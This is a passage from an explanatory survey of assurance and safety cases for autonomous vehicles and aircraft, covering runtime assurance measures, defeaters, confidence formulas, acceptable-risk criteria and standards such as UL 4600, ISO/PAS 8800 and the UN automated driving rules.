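The top goal in the rover's diagram is to patrol its surroundings successfully. It depends on three smaller goals: reaching each waypoint in time, avoiding collisions and keeping enough power. Each solution at the bottom is a utility function that the rover can calculate from live data. The solution for waypoints, for example, checks how long ago the rover last visited each one.

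When a utility function fails, the analyser works through the diagram to see whether the top goal still holds. It may, because the diagram can contain alternative arguments. The rover's case includes one argument for safe navigation with all its sensors and another for navigation with only some of them. If no alternative supports the top goal, the feedback loop picks an adaptation tactic and carries it out at a safe moment.

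Live data keep the argument closely connected to the system's behaviour, but they mainly show that a claim is true now. A full battery is good evidence that the rover has enough power, but a minute without a collision is very weak evidence that it avoids collisions. Evidence about rare events still has to come from tests and proofs.

AC-ROS also treats each utility function as either satisfied or not, with no estimate of confidence. Langford assumes that engineers have prepared a tactic for every combination of failures, and ten utility functions already produce 1,023 combinations. Langford describes how the system works but gives no measurements of how fast it reacts or how often it chooses well.

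### Evidence from people and from the system

Neither method can produce all the new evidence automatically. The vehicle can measure how often obstacles appear, but people have to label images and interpret new laws. Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019), in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, therefore propose a process in which people and the system jointly supply evidence throughout the system's life. They set out ten requirements for it. The system must, for instance, keep observing and measuring its sources of uncertainty and add new evidence to the argument. Three of the requirements are especially demanding:

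- **Evidence about the tools.** If a model checker supplies evidence during operation, somebody also has to show that the model checker is fit for this use.
- **Timely updates.** The new argument must be ready before the system does anything that the old argument did not cover.
- **Arguments people can read.** The people who approve the system, audit it or investigate its failures must be able to follow the argument.

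When the vehicle drives into thick fog, it has only seconds to react, which is too little time for an expert to revise the assurance case. Weyns and colleagues suggest that engineers verify a set of safe behaviours in advance, and that the running system check only whether its next step stays within that set. People can then concentrate on slower changes, such as a new regulation or a supplier's unannounced change to a component.

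Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues (2024) of NASA connect an assurance case to a ground control station, so that numbers supporting the case can change while the vehicle is operating. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, would revise the written argument only between missions. They argue that the written argument is mainly meant to convince people, and that during a mission the machine needs something it can calculate with.

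### Confidence as a number

Asaadi and colleagues define an assurance measure as the probability that a particular claim about the system is true, given what is currently known. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller steers accordingly. The claim is that the true distance is less than 2 metres.

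The researchers calculate the probability with a dynamic Bayesian network, which models how uncertain quantities influence one another over time. The network combines the current camera image, earlier position estimates and an alarm for unfamiliar images, and also predicts the aircraft's position for the next two seconds. If the probability of being at least 2 metres off the centreline reaches 30%, the claim no longer counts as assured. The system converts the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop. The researchers and their industrial partners chose 30% to balance the risk of leaving the runway against that of stopping too often.

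The table compares the measure with the aircraft's own estimate in simulations. A violation here means the aircraft really was too far from the centreline.

| Test conditions | Violations the aircraft's estimate recognised | Violations the assurance measure recognised | Acceptable positions the measure wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three morning tests | 85% to 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 2% |
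| Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 20% |

Under the overcast sky, the neural network was almost useless for recognising violations, and the measure would have prevented most of the resulting errors. But the simulated images used to build the measure came from the same collection of environments as those used to train the network. The researchers acknowledge that their validation was not exhaustive and that they struggled to get enough useful data.

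Unfamiliar images may also cause a problem. According to Asaadi and colleagues, the model then assigns the same probability to every possible position. It divides the runway into nine strips, seven of which lie within 2 metres of the centreline. If all nine are equally likely, the probability that the aircraft is too far from the centreline is 2/9, or 22%, which is below the 30% threshold. Having no information about the aircraft's position would therefore count as sufficient assurance. Engineers could make the probabilities proportional to strip width, which would give 87% on a 30-metre runway because the two outer strips are much wider than the others. They could also make the aircraft stop whenever the model has no useful information.

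An assurance measure describes the system, so researchers can compare it with the system's behaviour. Other methods calculate confidence from the assurance case itself. An assessor scores each item of evidence, and a formula combines the scores into a figure for the top claim. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed 12 such proposals. The evidence for each method was usually a plausible result for one example. Graydon and Holloway altered these examples and found that every method could also give implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed much more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to deploy a critical system.

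Two simple formulas, averaging and multiplication, illustrate the difficulty. Suppose nine items of evidence each score 99%, while the tenth, a brake test, scores zero. The average is 89%, although the vehicle cannot stop. Multiplication avoids this but penalises detail. If an assessor is 99% sure of each of six independent claims, the product is 94%. If a more careful author divides the same argument into 60 claims and the assessor is again 99% sure of each, the product is only 55%, so developers could raise their score by explaining less.

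The criticism applies to accepting a case because of a single calculated figure. Testing can still give useful bounds on failure rates when the assumptions behind those bounds hold.

### Looking for doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour guarding learned components over trusting them, argue in their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), that conventional assurance cases worked well for traditional systems but have worked poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. They want each step of the argument to be deductive where possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims supporting it are. They also want developers to search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument.

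*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a test in which the vehicle hit a dummy in fog. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim, such as the discovery that all the foggy test images were artificial. In the second case, the vehicle may still be safe.

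Developers can respond to a defeater in three ways. They can refute it, for example by repeating the tests in real fog. They can change the system or the claim, perhaps by excluding fog from the operational design domain. Or they can record it as a residual doubt that whoever approves the system must accept.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this method to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in the case is that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. The paper assumes that the remaining doubt concerns only how quickly monitoring detects an attack, not whether it does, and so treats the doubt as minor. It notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves thresholds to practitioners, who must therefore decide what counts as minor. The method thus replaces a questionable calculation with judgements that other people can examine.

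The main reason for seeking doubts is to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. People who write an assurance case usually work for the organisation that wants to deploy the system, and their task is to show that it is safe.

The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed key dangers. When the manufacturer handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The review found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and this assumption made the safety case a paperwork exercise instead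 of a search for hazards.

One accident cannot show how common the bias is, but errors can remain even in an assurance case published for others to check. Under SMIRK's requirements, 99% of five-image sequences must contain no more than one missed detection of a pedestrian, so at most 1% may contain two or more. In the results, Borg and colleagues use a limit of 3% and report that SMIRK meets it with 2.3%. SMIRK therefore fails the requirement as printed. The 99% may be a misprint, and there is no evidence that bias caused the mismatch, but a reader whose job was to find a failed requirement would probably have noticed it.

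There is much less evidence that Assurance 2.0 reduces confirmation bias than there is that the bias is a problem. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes counterclaims, and counter-cases that argue against the system, as ways to reduce it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) groups the doubts found in public safety cases, which could help developers who cannot think of objections to their own work. The paper leaves user testing to future work. The taxonomy will also contain few doubts about learned components if few of the existing cases include any.

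Who searches for defeaters probably also matters. Developers know the system best but have the most to lose from a serious defeater. An outside team has less to lose, though it may depend on the developer for information and future contracts.

### Who has to be convinced

The people affected by the vehicle face different decisions, so one document will not serve them all equally well.

| Group | What they decide | What they need |
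|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whether to release a version or keep working on it | The weakest points in the argument, and a list of the evidence each update invalidates |
| Operators | Whether to run the service today, and where | Current limits on weather and roads, live warnings and instructions for the whole fleet |
| Regulators | Whether to permit, restrict or stop the service | The full argument, including unfavourable evidence, and independent checks |
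| Users | Whether to ride, and how to respond to an alert | A short and honest account of what the vehicle cannot do |
| Bystanders | Usually nothing | Somebody who represents their interests, and figures for the risk to people like them |

Developers can meet some of these needs by asking people what they can use. Asaadi and colleagues refined the display of their assurance measure with feedback from the industrial partners who would use it. The final version was for the crew who observed the aircraft for safety, and they needed to see at a glance how certain the system's position estimate was.

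Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them, so an assurance case is of little use to a regulator if the developer can leave out the worst evidence. After the 2023 accident in San Francisco, Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted submitting a false report in a separate criminal case.

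Bystanders are in the weakest position because they cannot choose which cars drive past them, whereas a passenger can choose another taxi. Average figures may also hide risks to particular groups, as with the retrained detector that found more pedestrians overall but fewer wheelchair users. A regulator could require separate figures for such groups and let organisations that represent them propose defeaters. These organisations may know of situations the developers have never considered, such as a wheelchair user who has to use the road to get round a blocked pavement.

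### What counts as an acceptable risk

People who accept the evidence may still disagree about whether the remaining risk is low enough. Hawkins and colleagues list three sources for deciding this: the performance of an existing system, established standards, and the views of stakeholders such as users and experts. The main criteria in use are a fixed failure rate, a risk as low as reasonably practicable, and a comparison with human drivers.

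Suppose the vehicle seriously injures one pedestrian every 30 million kilometres, while human drivers on the same roads do so every 20 million. An extra sensor would cost 400 euros per vehicle and halve the risk.

- **Fixed rate.** If the limit is one serious injury per 100 million kilometres, the vehicle fails with or without the sensor.
- **As low as reasonably practicable.** Over 300,000 kilometres, a vehicle causes 0.01 serious injuries on average, and the sensor would prevent half of that. If preventing a serious injury is worth 300,000 euros, the benefit is 1,500 euros per vehicle. This is more than the sensor costs, so the developers have to fit it.
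- **Better than a human.** The vehicle passes without the sensor.

A fixed rate is clear and treats every developer alike, but by the 3/T rule, showing that a system meets the limit in the example would take 300 million kilometres without a serious injury. Aviation can use very low rates partly because engineers understand the components well enough to justify them by analysis. Nobody has a comparable analysis for a learned detector.

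British safety law uses the second criterion, known as ALARP. A company may refuse a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a sensor that cost somewhat more than 1,500 euros could still be compulsory. Britain's safety regulator has suggested that a risk to members of the public is normally unacceptable, whatever the cost of reducing it, if it exceeds one death per 10,000 people per year. ALARP gives developers a reason to keep improving a system that is already fairly safe. However, whether a system meets it depends on the value placed on avoiding an injury and on which measures the developers think of.

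The comparison with human drivers is the easiest to explain, and a large fleet can produce the data for it, as Waymo's record on surface streets shows. But the result depends on which drivers the developers compare against. The average includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, so a vehicle can beat the average while driving worse than a sober and attentive person. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 therefore uses "careful and competent human drivers" as its standard. The comparison also permits new kinds of accident if the total number of accidents falls. People may reasonably object to a car that drags somebody along the road when almost any human would have stopped.

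A regulator could combine these criteria by requiring the vehicle to be at least as safe as a careful driver for every group of road users, and then requiring any further measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. It would also have to set a level of confidence, because "95% sure that the risk is below the limit" is a stricter requirement than "more likely than not".

### Standards and driving rules

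Three recent sets of rules treat these questions differently. UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, is an international specification for AI in road vehicles. The United Nations rules for automated driving systems are intended for national vehicle regulation, and a UN working party agreed their text in January 2026.

| | UL 4600 | ISO/PAS 8800 | UN rules on automated driving |
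|---|---|---|---|
| What the argument covers | The whole autonomous product | The AI system and its contribution to the vehicle's safety | The automated driving system and the manufacturer's safety management |
| Acceptable risk | Developers must state and justify their criteria; the standard sets no figure | Comes from the safety requirements for the vehicle | No unreasonable risk, and at least the safety of a competent and careful human driver |
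| Who checks it | The developer and an independent assessor | Depends on how the company or its customers apply the specification | The approval authority, or the manufacturer in countries with self-certification |
| After release | Monitor indicators that could show a claim in the safety case to be false | Monitor the AI system in operation and respond to problems | Monitor vehicles in service and report to the authorities |

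UL 4600 is the closest to Assurance 2.0, since it gives developers long lists of hazards and pitfalls that their case must address. Developers can also use its indicators to keep the case current. If the vehicle's case assumes that the monitor raises a false alarm in no more than 10% of harmless contexts, they can measure the rate and, when it rises, reopen the argument. But a developer can choose a weak criterion for acceptable risk, which leaves it to the assessor to object.

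ISO/PAS 8800, like AMLAS, has a narrower task. It can help show that the detector meets its requirements, but a separate argument has to establish that a vehicle with such a detector is safe enough. The specification builds on the car industry's existing standards for faults in electronics and for hazards that arise even when nothing is broken.

The UN rules go furthest towards defining acceptable risk, although their "competent and careful" standard still needs interpretation. Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes would hardly count under a criterion based on injury rates, but a competent and careful driver would normally recognise a row of cones and stay out of the lane. An authority applying the UN standard could therefore find that the cars fell short before anybody was hurt.
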